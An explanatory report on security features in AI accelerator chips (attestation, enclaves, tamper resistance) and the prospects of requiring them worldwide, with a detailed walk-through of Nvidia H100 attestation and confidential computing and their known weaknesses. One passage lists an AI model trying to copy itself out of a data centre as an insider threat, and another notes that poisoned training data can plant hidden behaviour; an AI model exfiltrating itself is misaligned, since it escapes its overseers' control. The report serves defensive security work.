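# Cyber-secure hardware for AI accelerators, and whether it can be required worldwide

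## What a secure AI chip protects, and against whom

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which developed from graphics chips, are the best known. Google makes its own accelerator, the TPU, and OpenAI has designed one with Broadcom, called Jalapeño, which it plans to start deploying by the end of 2026. Developers use accelerators to train a model, adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, and then to run it for users, which is called inference.

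Cyber-secure hardware for AI accelerators means features inside the chip that protect models and data from theft and sabotage, or that let someone check remotely what the chip is and what it is running. Phones and ordinary servers have had such features for years. Since 2024, AI companies, research institutes and the UK government have argued for them in accelerators too, and some policy researchers want export rules to favour chips that have them. Whether states could require them in every advanced chip worldwide depends first on what the features protect and whom they can stop.

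### The machine and its secrets

An accelerator sits in a server beside an ordinary processor, the CPU, which runs the operating system and gives the accelerator its work. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes how this works with Nvidia's H100 GPU. A program on the CPU launches each computation on the GPU and also handles the users' unencrypted text and the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. An intruder who controls an unprotected CPU can therefore read both the text and the weights without attacking the accelerator.

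A server commonly holds eight accelerators. To train a large model, operators link thousands of accelerators through fast connections such as NVLink and InfiniBand, and the model's working data constantly crosses those links.

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or a message on a cable, but it doesn't protect the weights while the chip is using them, because the chip needs the actual numbers in order to multiply them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that inference requires full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights, and that methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers cannot yet handle models of this size. The weights therefore have to exist in readable form somewhere while the model runs, and the practical aim is to make that place small and closed.

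Suppose a laboratory rents 1,000 GPUs in a foreign data centre and puts its best model on them to answer customers' requests. The laboratory owns the model, the customers own their prompts and the answers, and the data centre's operator owns the machines. In the scheme that Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out, neither the laboratory nor its customers should have to trust anyone else involved with their secrets, and the operator wants to be able to assure both that it cannot see those secrets.

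The laboratory's biggest worry is the theft of its model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, concentrated on them because they condense the data, the algorithms and the great deal of computing that went into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief with the weights pays only to run the model, not to train it, and nobody can then enforce the developer's restrictions or monitor how the thief uses it.

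Customers care about their own data, which may be source code, medical records or business plans. Another goal is integrity, meaning that training and inference run as the laboratory intended. An attacker who can alter the training data can plant a hidden behaviour in the model, and one who can alter the software can change the model's answers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most heavily defended laboratories, also includes availability. A chip can do little to protect availability, since the operator of the foreign data centre can always cut the power.

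A secure chip also does little to protect ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), estimates that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of those improvements can be explained in a short conversation, so an adversary who hires the right engineer may not need the weights. This limits what any hardware rule can achieve.

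### Four attackers and five levels

A remote hacker comes in over the network, takes over the operating system on one of the 125 servers and reads the server's memory. Another customer of the same data centre may already have a program running on the same machine, and needs only a flaw in the isolation between the two customers' programs. Renting whole servers costs more but removes most of the second danger.

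The operator's own staff don't need to exploit a security flaw to read data in the host's memory. The infrastructure provider can read anything there unless confidential computing prevents it, according to *Security Model*, documentation from Cohere, an AI company that sells protected inference. An outsider can get the same access by stealing an administrator's password or bribing a technician.

A state with physical access is the worst case. Its agents can open the server, put probes on the wiring or take a board away to a laboratory. If the data centre is on that state's territory, they may not need to break in. RAND mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state working in secret, and warned that model weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. An AI lab that rents data centre capacity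 abroad may be accepting this risk.

The AI system itself is a newer entry on the list. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) lists the actions of deployed autonomous agents as a threat, and Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. They expect the defences against states to cover much of this threat, though their first draft has no measures specific to it.

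These attackers have very different resources, and most later work ranks them as RAND's 2024 report did. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and sorted attackers into five numbered classes by the people, time and money they have. Each security level (SL) is the protection that should hold off the class with the same number.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
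|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

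A bribed technician at the foreign data centre fits best at SL3, although RAND wrote that definition with the laboratory's own employees in mind. The host state belongs at SL4 or SL5. The budgets need careful reading because a state reuses its tools, so its next break-in costs far less than its first. The rows for the higher levels are much less certain than those for the lower ones. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on the top two levels ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would stop everybody to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

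The scale has changed little since. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker classes, renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for "weight security level") and added a parallel set of levels for algorithmic insights. Most writers still use the original SL numbers.

### Three families of protection

The first family is attestation. Each of the 1,000 GPUs produces a signed report identifying itself and its firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip's own controllers. The laboratory withholds its decryption keys from any chip whose report fails the check.

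A secure enclave is an isolated area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The model's weights arrive encrypted, are decrypted only inside the enclave, and never leave it unencrypted. Engineers call it confidential computing when a whole workload runs this way.

Tamper resistance addresses attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Shields and coatings make the chip hard to open, and related designs leave visible traces of interference or erase the keys when a sensor detects it.

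The three depend on one another. A signed report can't be trusted if someone has extracted the signing key from the chip, and an enclave offers little protection if a probe can read the memory next to it.

In *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022) argue for building security into hardware because software and firmware expose more to attack and are relatively easy to modify, whereas a small fixed component can anchor every later check. They add that such a component helps even where physical security is lacking, but that is too hopeful for today's accelerators if the attacker is a state. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and that Nvidia's Blackwell generation still relies on a CPU enclave for memory isolation and code verification.

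RAND's SL4 already required confidential computing in which the enclave withstands physical attack, the key to the weights is generated inside the enclave and never leaves it, and only audited, signed code runs. GPU enclaves did not meet the first of these requirements in 2024. RAND also doubted that a standard cloud service could meet SL4, and it described SL5 as "currently not possible". Even a perfect chip would be only one layer of defence, since SL4 requires four independent layers and SL5 requires eight.

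Enclaves and attestation can give the laboratory with its 1,000 rented GPUs real protection against the hacker, the neighbouring customer and the curious administrator. Protection against someone who can open the cabinet depends mostly on the operator's locks and guards. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* acknowledges that the company's own design relies on its computing providers for physical security until the hardware improves.

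### Protecting the owner or restricting the owner

So far every feature has served somebody who chose it. The same components can also serve somebody the chip's owner never invited.

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives examples of how a chip could let an outsider check or restrict its owner. The chip could answer signals from servers at known locations, which would let officials check that it is not in China. It could restrict the owner by limiting fast communication to a set number of other chips, which would keep a buyer from assembling a cluster for frontier training. Or it could require a licence that runs down with use, and slow down or stop when the licence is exhausted.

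CNAS recognises that this difference matters and contrasts a good precedent with a bad one. Apple's Secure Enclave protects the phone owner's data, while the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, sold as a security device, had a built-in back door for officials. But CNAS also credits Apple's module with preventing unauthorised applications, which restricts the phone's owner and makes the contrast less clear.

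The argument goes back to at least 2003, when computer makers were promoting "trusted computing" for the PC. In *Trusted Computing* (2003), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Schoen objected that it would let third parties enforce policies on people's computers against their wishes. Helping owners defend their machines was progress, Schoen said in EFF's announcement, "but treating computer owners themselves as the bad guys is not." In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen proposed letting the owner, and only the owner, make the machine issue an inaccurate attestation. Owners could still find out whether someone had altered their computers, but outsiders could no longer use the attestation against them. The industry group behind the standard resisted the idea.

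Schoen's override would let the operator, who owns the 1,000 GPUs, make a chip send a false report. The laboratory renting them would then have no reason to release its weights, because attestation is useful to it only if the operator cannot overrule it. The override suits a person with one PC but fails for rented machines, where the owner is one of the people to guard against.

So a feature isn't bad just because it shuts out the owner. Whether the owner agreed to it seems a better test. The data centre operator offers enclaves because customers pay for them, and can stop offering them. It never agreed to a licence that a foreign government can let lapse. For any proposed feature, it helps to ask who sets the rule that the chip enforces and whether the owner can switch the feature off.

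Most disputes about mandates concern whether the required features serve the chip's owner or let others control its use. A law that requires chips to support attestation and enclaves, but lets the owner decide whether to use them, resembles a product-safety rule. A law that requires location checks or licences looks to a foreign buyer like outside control of its data centre. The dispute is hard to settle because both kinds of feature use much of the same hardware. CNAS presents this overlap as an advantage, since research on one helps the other. A suspicious buyer could instead conclude that a chip secured for the laboratory's benefit needs few further changes before somebody else can license its use.

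### Where the proposal came from

The call for secure accelerators has two origins, and they match the two kinds of feature.

One purpose of secure AI chips is export control. According to CNAS, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on AI chips for China in October 2023 and invited proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models, with a possible exemption from the controls as the reward. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) extended the idea beyond American policy in *Interim Report*, proposing "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms inside accelerators that could support international agreements on AI.

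The other origin is the laboratories' fear of theft. OpenAI's post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (3 May 2024) listed six security measures, starting with trusted computing for accelerators. It called for GPUs that can prove they are genuine, weights that stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, and a unique cryptographic identity for each chip, so that only GPUs belonging to authorised parties could decrypt a model. OpenAI warned that enclaves on CPUs had suffered vulnerabilities and that nobody should expect the GPU versions to be flawless. RAND's report of the same year found overwhelming agreement among its experts that confidential computing was the strategic next step, though not yet ready for production.

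The requests have since become more specific. In 2025 Anthropic urged hardware designers that had not yet built confidential computing into their chips to consider doing so. In January 2026 the UK government asked industry and academia for evidence on eight research areas, including attestation for AI clusters and ways to verify that a system runs exactly the approved weights. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, proposes a national programme to reach the top security level. The version on the website of the think tank IFP gives the White House two to three years to coordinate it.

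Thiergart and colleagues published the most detailed list of features in March 2026. They ask for a root of trust in the accelerator (the part, fixed at manufacture, on which all later checks depend), memory that the accelerator can block the host from accessing, encryption on the links between accelerators, tamper protection for the cores and memory where data is readable, and a guarantee that only authorised code runs. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they warn that these features take years to develop, so buyers need to request them before the chip's architecture is settled.

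OpenAI and Anthropic addressed these requests to chipmakers and fellow researchers, and neither asked a legislature to make the features compulsory. CNAS did address the government, but it asked for research money, common standards and lighter export rules for chips with the features. A worldwide requirement would go well beyond these requests.

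## Proving what a chip is and what it is running

Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic have asked chipmakers for depends on attestation. A laboratory that encrypts its model for one particular chip needs to know that the chip is genuine and that its firmware won't pass the weights to the operator. If the laboratory rents 1,000 GPUs in a foreign data centre, sending someone to inspect them wouldn't help, because looking at a chip doesn't reveal its firmware. All the laboratory's evidence arrives over a network that belongs to the operator, whom it is trying to guard against.

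*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025; presented at MLSys 2026) gives a detailed public account of the process for Nvidia's H100, though Nvidia didn't write it. The researchers pieced it together by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing what they saw with Nvidia's patents. Some of the account is inference, because the firmware is closed and they could only observe it from outside.

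### A key that stays in the chip

Attestation uses two pieces of cryptography. The first is a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. A verifier can therefore check whether a chip runs a certain version of its firmware just by comparing two short strings. Engineers call a hash recorded for this purpose a measurement. Nvidia's BlueField-3 network processor, for instance, carries a 384-bit hash of its hardware configuration and earliest replaceable firmware, and a second hash of the firmware it runs afterwards, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

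A digital signature shows who produced a message. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can create the signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. The check fails if the message has changed since it was signed. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company or chip.

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key, called the device identity key, into fuses inside each H100, and nobody can change it afterwards. Evidence from Gu and colleagues indicates that only one controller on the chip, a security processor called SEC2, can read the key. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key, so the chip can identify itself by signing data without revealing the private key.

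### Checking the firmware at start-up

The H100 has several small controllers, each with its own firmware. Anyone who could replace that firmware could defeat the protections that depend on it. *FAARM* (2025), which proposes a defence for Arm's Mali graphics chips, says that malicious controller firmware on those chips could copy data out of protected memory or, worse, quietly alter the AI's outputs.

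Secure boot is designed to prevent this. On the H100, it begins with code in read-only memory inside a controller called the Foundation Security Processor. This code is part of the root of trust, and nothing on the chip checks it. The code verifies the signature on the controller's firmware before that firmware runs. Some boards also have a separate Microchip security chip that verifies the same firmware.

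The next controller manages the rest of the GPU. Its firmware comes in two parts with the ordinary driver on the host computer, so a hostile operator can access the files before the GPU loads them. The driver places them in unprotected memory and gives the Foundation Security Processor the location of the first part, along with its hashes and signatures. The security processor copies that part and checks the signature. Once running, the first part copies the second into the GPU's memory and checks it too. The operator can withhold or corrupt the firmware, but a corrupted copy won't start.

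SEC2, the controller with access to the identity key, starts last, but it is unclear how. An Nvidia engineer wrote on a forum that the managing controller starts it, but the hand-over happens out of sight inside the chip. In the later Blackwell generation, the driver code suggests that SEC2 can start the managing controller instead. An Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents also name different controllers as the one that performs attestation. Gu and colleagues point out that this makes no difference to security, since both controllers are inside the trusted boundary. It does matter to someone drafting a rule, who would do better to require that only signed firmware runs than to name the parts that ensure it.

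The laboratory cannot learn anything from secure boot alone, because all these checks take place inside the chip. Secure boot also does not establish which version is running. Old firmware with a known vulnerability still carries a valid signature, and it will start unless the chip also blocks old versions.

The H100 ties its signing key to its firmware. During start-up it combines the fused secret with measurements of specific firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, so different firmware would give a different key. The chip then uses its permanent identity key to sign a certificate for the new public key. That certificate carries a firmware identifier, which the verifier later compares with the chip's report.

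### One check from beginning to end

Suppose the laboratory is about to send its weights to the first of its 1,000 GPUs. It runs a verifier, the program that requests and checks the evidence, in a protected virtual machine on the server's CPU.

The verifier first generates a random 32-byte number, called a nonce, which the GPU must include in its signed report. A report that the operator recorded last week would contain the wrong number.

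Next the verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies one for its attestation key and one for its permanent identity. The driver supplies the other three, which cover Nvidia's provisioning authority, the chip model and Nvidia's root authority. Each certificate is verified using the one above it, except the root, which is self-signed. A compromised driver could supply a false root with a complete set of false certificates beneath it, so the verifier discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* treats any number of certificates other than five as a failure.

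Nvidia may have revoked a certificate since issuing it, for example after a theft, even if its signature is valid. The verifier therefore queries an Nvidia server, which returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each certificate. In a published sample result from Intel's own verification service, the chip's certificates expire on 31 December 9999 (Intel, 2026), so revocation is the only practical way to withdraw trust from such a chip.

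The verifier then requests the report. It contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also has a separate block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier checks the report's signature against the attestation certificate and looks for its own nonce in the report.

The verifier needs reference values to check the 64 hashes against. Using the version names in the report, it downloads two files of these values from Nvidia, one for the driver and one for the firmware stored on the card, and checks Nvidia's signature on both. It then compares the hashes with the values that the files allow, and any mismatch leads to rejection.

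The result of the check is either true or false. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists about thirty findings that come with it, including whether secure boot was on and whether the chip's debugging features were off. If a mismatch persists after a reset, Nvidia advises the user to stop using the device and report it to the machine's owner.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body behind many of these standards, warns that a verifier adds no security if it only logs results that nobody reads. The verifier needs something to grant or withhold based on the result, which for the laboratory is the key to the weights. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs per request, so the laboratory could check its whole fleet with 125 requests, one for each server.

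### What a pass does not prove

A matching hash shows that the chip runs the firmware Nvidia published. If that firmware has a security flaw, every unmodified copy has it too and still produces the matching hash. Gu and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind on their H100 test system, including unencrypted details of the commands that pass between CPU and GPU. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is linked to something like an audit. It considers an unexplained hash worthless if a state can force a cloud company to install a compromised build.

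The GPU's report also leaves out most of the software. One user of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, compiled an altered version of the kernel driver, which the operating system uses to control the GPU, and attestation still passed. A reply in the resulting forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explained that the GPU's measurements cover firmware and fuses but that Nvidia's attestation doesn't check this driver directly. The driver runs on the CPU, so a separate report from the CPU has to cover it. Intel therefore calls checking only the GPU an incomplete solution.

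Even with both reports, the approved program may do harm. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of a photo-storage service that runs, unaltered, in a protected virtual machine. The attestation confirms which software is running, but somebody has to read the code to find out whether it keeps the photos private or copies them elsewhere. Settings can matter as much as code. Gloria Z cites the security firm Trail of Bits, whose audit of WhatsApp's private AI system warned about feature flags and environment variables that affect a program's behaviour but fall outside the measurement.

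A further problem for a regulator is that the attested program may not be the only one running. The operator could start a second virtual machine and show the inspector reports from only the first. Gloria Z estimates that if a data centre with 10,000 GPUs hid 1 per cent of its capacity this way, the hidden part would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict threshold in one proposed treaty on AI, in about 100 days. To find workloads that attestation doesn't cover, the inspector needs other evidence, such as power consumption.

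Physical changes may not show up in the report either. Attaching a probe to a wire doesn't change the firmware or fuses, so every hash stays the same. Nvidia's scheme, like other commercial ones, doesn't try to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

### How the check breaks down

Anyone who obtains a chip's signing key can produce valid reports for firmware that the chip never ran. If the key belongs to a single GPU, Nvidia can revoke that GPU's certificate once it learns of the theft. A key that Nvidia uses to certify chips would be far more valuable, because the thief could certify any number of GPUs that don't exist. Revoking that key's certificate would also invalidate the certificates of all the genuine chips that depend on it. Gloria Z calls the origin of these keys the hardest part of the technology to accept.

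An attacker who hasn't stolen a key can still pass off a genuine GPU's report as coming from another machine. Suppose the operator has a genuine, unmodified GPU and a second machine that it has tampered with. The laboratory sends its nonce to the tampered machine, which forwards it to the genuine GPU and returns that GPU's answer. The signature is valid and the nonce is fresh. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats this kind of relay as the main threat to a customer who wants to know where a virtual machine is running.

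Researchers have used the trick against Nvidia's GPUs. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, nothing in a GPU's report binds it to the virtual machine the GPU serves, and an attack called TEE.fail exploited this by passing off one GPU's report as another's. The remedy is to bind the reports together. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that places the GPU's report inside an Intel CPU's report, so that one signature covers both. A draft at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, defines a common format for results covering the CPU, the virtual machine and the GPUs as a single set. However, binding makes security depend more on the CPU's key, which TEE.fail extracts from Intel processors through physical access.

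Genuine chips can also fail attestation. When a memory channel in certain Hopper GPUs becomes defective, Nvidia can switch it off permanently by programming fuses, and the GPU then works normally. But the repair changes the chip's measurements, and driver versions before 550.127.05 didn't accept the new measurements as valid. Nvidia told customers that the resulting attestation failures weren't security breaches and that they should update the driver.

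Some reference values have also been missing. In the Nvidia forum thread *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a prospective buyer of the H200, the H100's successor, asked whether anyone had attestation working on it, since Nvidia's service had no file for one of the chip's firmware versions. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that Trustee, a separate verification tool, still didn't fully support the H200's measurements.

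False alarms are disruptive in a large cluster. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a supercomputer with thousands of TPUs needs almost every part working, so widespread failures can leave the whole machine idle. Operators who have experienced this will be tempted to turn the check off. The check can also wrongly pass a vulnerable chip if the reference values still include a version with a known hole. This error is easier to miss and causes no disruption at first. Gloria Z argues that everyone should treat older versions as insecure as soon as a patch exists. A mandate would need a grace period, since few operators can update 1,000 GPUs in a day, and vulnerable chips would count as compliant during that period.

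The procedure also depends on Nvidia's servers. Intel warns that its combined check of CPU and GPU returns no result if Nvidia's verification service is unavailable, and that the nonce can expire during a long delay. Customers can run the comparison locally, but they still need reference values and revocation answers from Nvidia. They can store copies of these using software that Nvidia supplies. Under licence terms that Nvidia (2026) revised in September, a company that stores copies for its customers must publish how often it refreshes them. Stored copies keep a data centre running through an outage, but a chip whose certificate Nvidia has revoked may still pass until the copies are refreshed.

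### One company at every step

Nvidia makes the key, certifies it, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and answers the revocation query. It will also do the comparison in its own cloud, an option its documentation labels "Most Secure". An independent verifier can recheck every signature, but it can't detect a false statement that Nvidia has signed. Most of the firmware is closed-source, so outsiders also can't build it themselves and check it against the published hashes.

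Nvidia tries to reassure users of its cloud service by running it in an attested enclave. The service's list of error messages includes a failure to fetch a "Nitro Attestation Document", which suggests that the enclave belongs to Amazon. If so, a laboratory that uses the service relies on two American companies.

For a buyer who trusts Nvidia, this is ordinary reliance on a supplier. But a Chinese regulator who checked an H100 the same way would learn only what Nvidia was willing to sign.

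Revocation also gives Nvidia some power over chips it has already sold. A GPU with a revoked certificate can still compute, but a laboratory that follows the procedure will refuse to send it a model. Nvidia's result format has a separate warning for a certificate on hold, which usually means a temporary suspension in certificate systems.

Nvidia's remote service collects the IP address and unique identity of the GPUs it checks. Commercial use requires a paid licence, with terms that let Nvidia audit the customer's usage records. In 2025 Nvidia announced that from August it would limit the rate of requests from users without an access key. Many cloud products have similar conditions, but a law obliging every operator to attest its chips would force them to buy a licence from a company the law is supposed to regulate. The drafters could avoid that by requiring chipmakers to give free access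 to reference values and revocation data.

Gloria Z suggests involving several parties' keys, so that no single company could approve a false report. Another possibility is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny random differences in each chip's silicon. The factory then wouldn't need to generate the key or keep a copy, but somebody would still have to record which keys belong to genuine chips.

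### Other makers and an open design

A worldwide rule can't be written around Nvidia's scheme alone. AMD has a comparable one for its server CPUs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes how a key rooted in the silicon signs a report on a protected virtual machine, and how the machine's owner can commit in advance to the measurement the machine should have. Gu and colleagues ran their H100s in a server with AMD CPUs, so an AMD report can supply the CPU half of an Nvidia check. The report covers only the processor and the virtual machine, so a rule that included AMD's Instinct accelerators would have to require evidence from those chips too.

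Google has mentioned enclave support for its TPUs in its plans for private AI services, according to Gloria Z. However, a customer who rents a TPU from Google's cloud relies on Google for the chip, the building and the certificate. When a customer rents Nvidia GPUs from another company's cloud, faking a report with Nvidia's own keys would probably require help from both companies. The Trusted Computing Group considers this separation a safeguard against collusion, and acknowledges that the situation is more complicated when cloud companies make their own chips.

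Amazon is in the same position because it designs both its servers' security hardware and its own Trainium accelerators. Its Nitro Enclaves let customers confirm that exactly their software is running in an isolated part of an Amazon server. In an example from Gloria Z, a customer protects an AI agent with an enclave, but the agent sends its prompts to a language model outside it. The attestation therefore covers a small program but not the accelerators that run the model.

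Huawei's Ascend accelerators pose the reverse political problem, because any attestation scheme that followed Nvidia's pattern would require American and European verifiers to trust certificates from a Chinese company. A rule that accepted certificates only from friendly makers would hardly be worldwide, but accepting every maker's certificates would make the rule only as reliable as the least trustworthy maker.

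The most developed answer to this is an open root of trust called Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. Caliptra is a block of circuitry and firmware that a designer can build into a larger chip. Its design is public, so engineers from any country can look for flaws or back doors, and a testing laboratory could study one root of trust instead of a separate, secret one from each maker.

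Adoption is still limited. Gloria Z names Caliptra, OpenTitan and Tropic Square as established open projects and cites Chromebooks as a commercial product that contains such a design, but Chromebooks are very different from AI accelerators. The H100 starts from Nvidia's own closed controllers, and a later agreement among makers cannot replace the read-only code in chips already installed.

Makers have made more progress on a common format for attestation. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standardizes how a device presents its certificates and measurements, and the H100 already uses it. Nvidia has extended SPDM-based attestation to several of its network and switch chips, which large clusters also need. A law could require this format well before it could require a shared root of trust.

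Caliptra would open the start of the chain to inspection, but the maker would still certify each chip's keys, and the accelerator's other firmware could stay closed. Chip fabrication also remains opaque even where the design is public, as Gloria Z notes. An auditor could read all of Caliptra's code and still be unable to tell from a finished chip whether the factory had built that design or a slightly different one.

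## Keeping models and data encrypted while in use

After a GPU has passed attestation, the laboratory still has to load its weights onto the chip, which it can only do through a server that the operator controls. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights on that route, and Nvidia's version is the best documented. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives the company's own account, and Gu and colleagues worked out much of the rest on the H100.

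### The route into the GPU

Nvidia's GPUs can offer confidential computing only in a server whose CPU can run confidential virtual machines, as recent server processors from Intel and AMD can. A confidential virtual machine works like any other rented machine, except that the host's operating system and administrators can't read its memory. The processor keeps a separate key for each of these machines, encrypts whatever the machine writes to memory and decrypts it when the machine reads it back.

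When the GPU starts in confidential mode, it sets aside a protected region of its memory. A firewall then blocks the host from that region and from almost all the registers that control the chip. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all of the roughly four million register addresses on an H100. In confidential mode, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 still returned a value. Nvidia publishes no full list of what its registers do.

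The driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU then establish a shared secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Each sends the other a number, and both can then calculate the same secret, but an eavesdropper who records both numbers can't. On the H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret, with different keys for different directions and kinds of traffic. The laboratory's programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds.

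The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so data passes through a shared area called a bounce buffer, which anyone in control of the host can read. To send a block of weights, the driver encrypts it inside the virtual machine and puts the encrypted copy in the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches it, checks it and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return by the same steps in reverse. Each message carries a tag that no longer matches if anyone alters the message. Both ends also count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so the GPU rejects an old message that an attacker sends again.

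Inside the protected region, the GPU works on unencrypted data. Once a compute engine accesses that region, the hardware blocks the engine from all other memory. Copy engines encrypt any data they move out of the region.

A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange partial results over NVLink many times for every token they produce. Blackwell GPUs, unlike Hopper GPUs, encrypt this traffic. When the laboratory gives up a GPU, the chip deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the next customer can use it.

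### Where the data is still readable

The weights are readable inside the CPU while it handles them, in the GPU's cores and in the GPU's memory, though sources disagree about the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the weights stay encrypted there. Gu and colleagues, and Verma and Drean (2026) in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, say that they must be unencrypted. The copy engines decrypt the data on its way into the memory, which fits Gu's account. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, so a thief would have to open the package to read it.

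In an eight-GPU Hopper server, the traffic between the GPUs is also readable. Nvidia treats the GPUs and the switches that connect them as one closed group and assumes that nobody will tap the connections.

Some people can also get in through the software. Many data centres manage their virtual machines with a program called Kubernetes, and *EnclaveX* points out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and read the data there. It proposes releasing keys only to an attested application, so that getting into the machine isn't enough to obtain them.

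### Gaps in the H100's data paths

Gu and colleagues identified six paths by which data moves between the virtual machine and the H100. None of the leaks they found exposes weights or prompts, but several reveal what the GPU is doing, and a few might let an attacker interfere with it.

The most serious weakness concerns the commands that the driver sends to the GPU's main controller. The driver encrypts the content of each command but not the header, which includes the command's length and place in the queue. An operator could watch when commands arrive and guess what some of them are from their length. The operator might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing their queue positions, but couldn't forge one.

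An observer could also use timing to distinguish some transfers by size. Among the 4,394 small transfers the researchers recorded between the CPU and the controller, those of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer than those of 256 bytes or fewer. When memory is erased, an attacker could see the erase commands and tamper with the signal that reports the job as done. A driver update may not be enough to fix this, because the security processor that erases the memory can decrypt messages but apparently can't encrypt them.

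Gu and colleagues couldn't inspect the path that matters most to the laboratory, which carries its weights, prompts and own programs. This data travels through CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on its GPUs, and important parts of CUDA are closed, so they could only infer that the data must be encrypted. Asad and Grunseid have since supplied some evidence. While 8.25 gibibytes of data moved from a B200 to the CPU, they counted calls to decrypt a total of 8.44 gibibytes. This suggests that large transfers are encrypted, at least in that direction and on a newer chip.

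Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the headers and hiding timing differences. They used drivers from the 550 and 570 series, while the 2026 benchmarks used version 595, so Nvidia may have closed some of the gaps. A rule requiring only that data be "encrypted outside the chip" would not make clear whether the H100 that Gu and colleagues tested complied.

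### From one GPU to a whole rack

Nvidia's products now support confidential computing on more than one GPU at a time, though some recent papers give the impression that they don't. Gu and colleagues report that their server supported only one, and *EnclaveX*, from June 2026, tested a single H200. Both papers describe their own test machines accurately.

Nvidia's white paper dates the early-access release for Hopper to July 2023 and the general release to February 2024. At that stage a confidential virtual machine could use one GPU. A second mode, which Nvidia later made generally available, gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a Hopper server but leaves NVLink unencrypted.

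Blackwell added the missing encryption in stages. The August 2025 edition of the white paper describes up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted links, but Nvidia's release notes from the same month list the B200 only for single-GPU use (Nvidia, 2025). By June 2026, two companies had published tests of eight-GPU Blackwell servers. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* now confirms support for up to eight GPUs on the B200 and its successor, the B300.

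Blackwell also reduced the number of parts that the laboratory has to trust. The switch between Hopper GPUs can read their data, and it adds up their partial results so that the GPUs don't have to. On Blackwell the switch receives only encrypted data, which it can't add up, so the GPUs do the sums themselves. Verma and Drean welcome the added security but expect the loss of speed to last.

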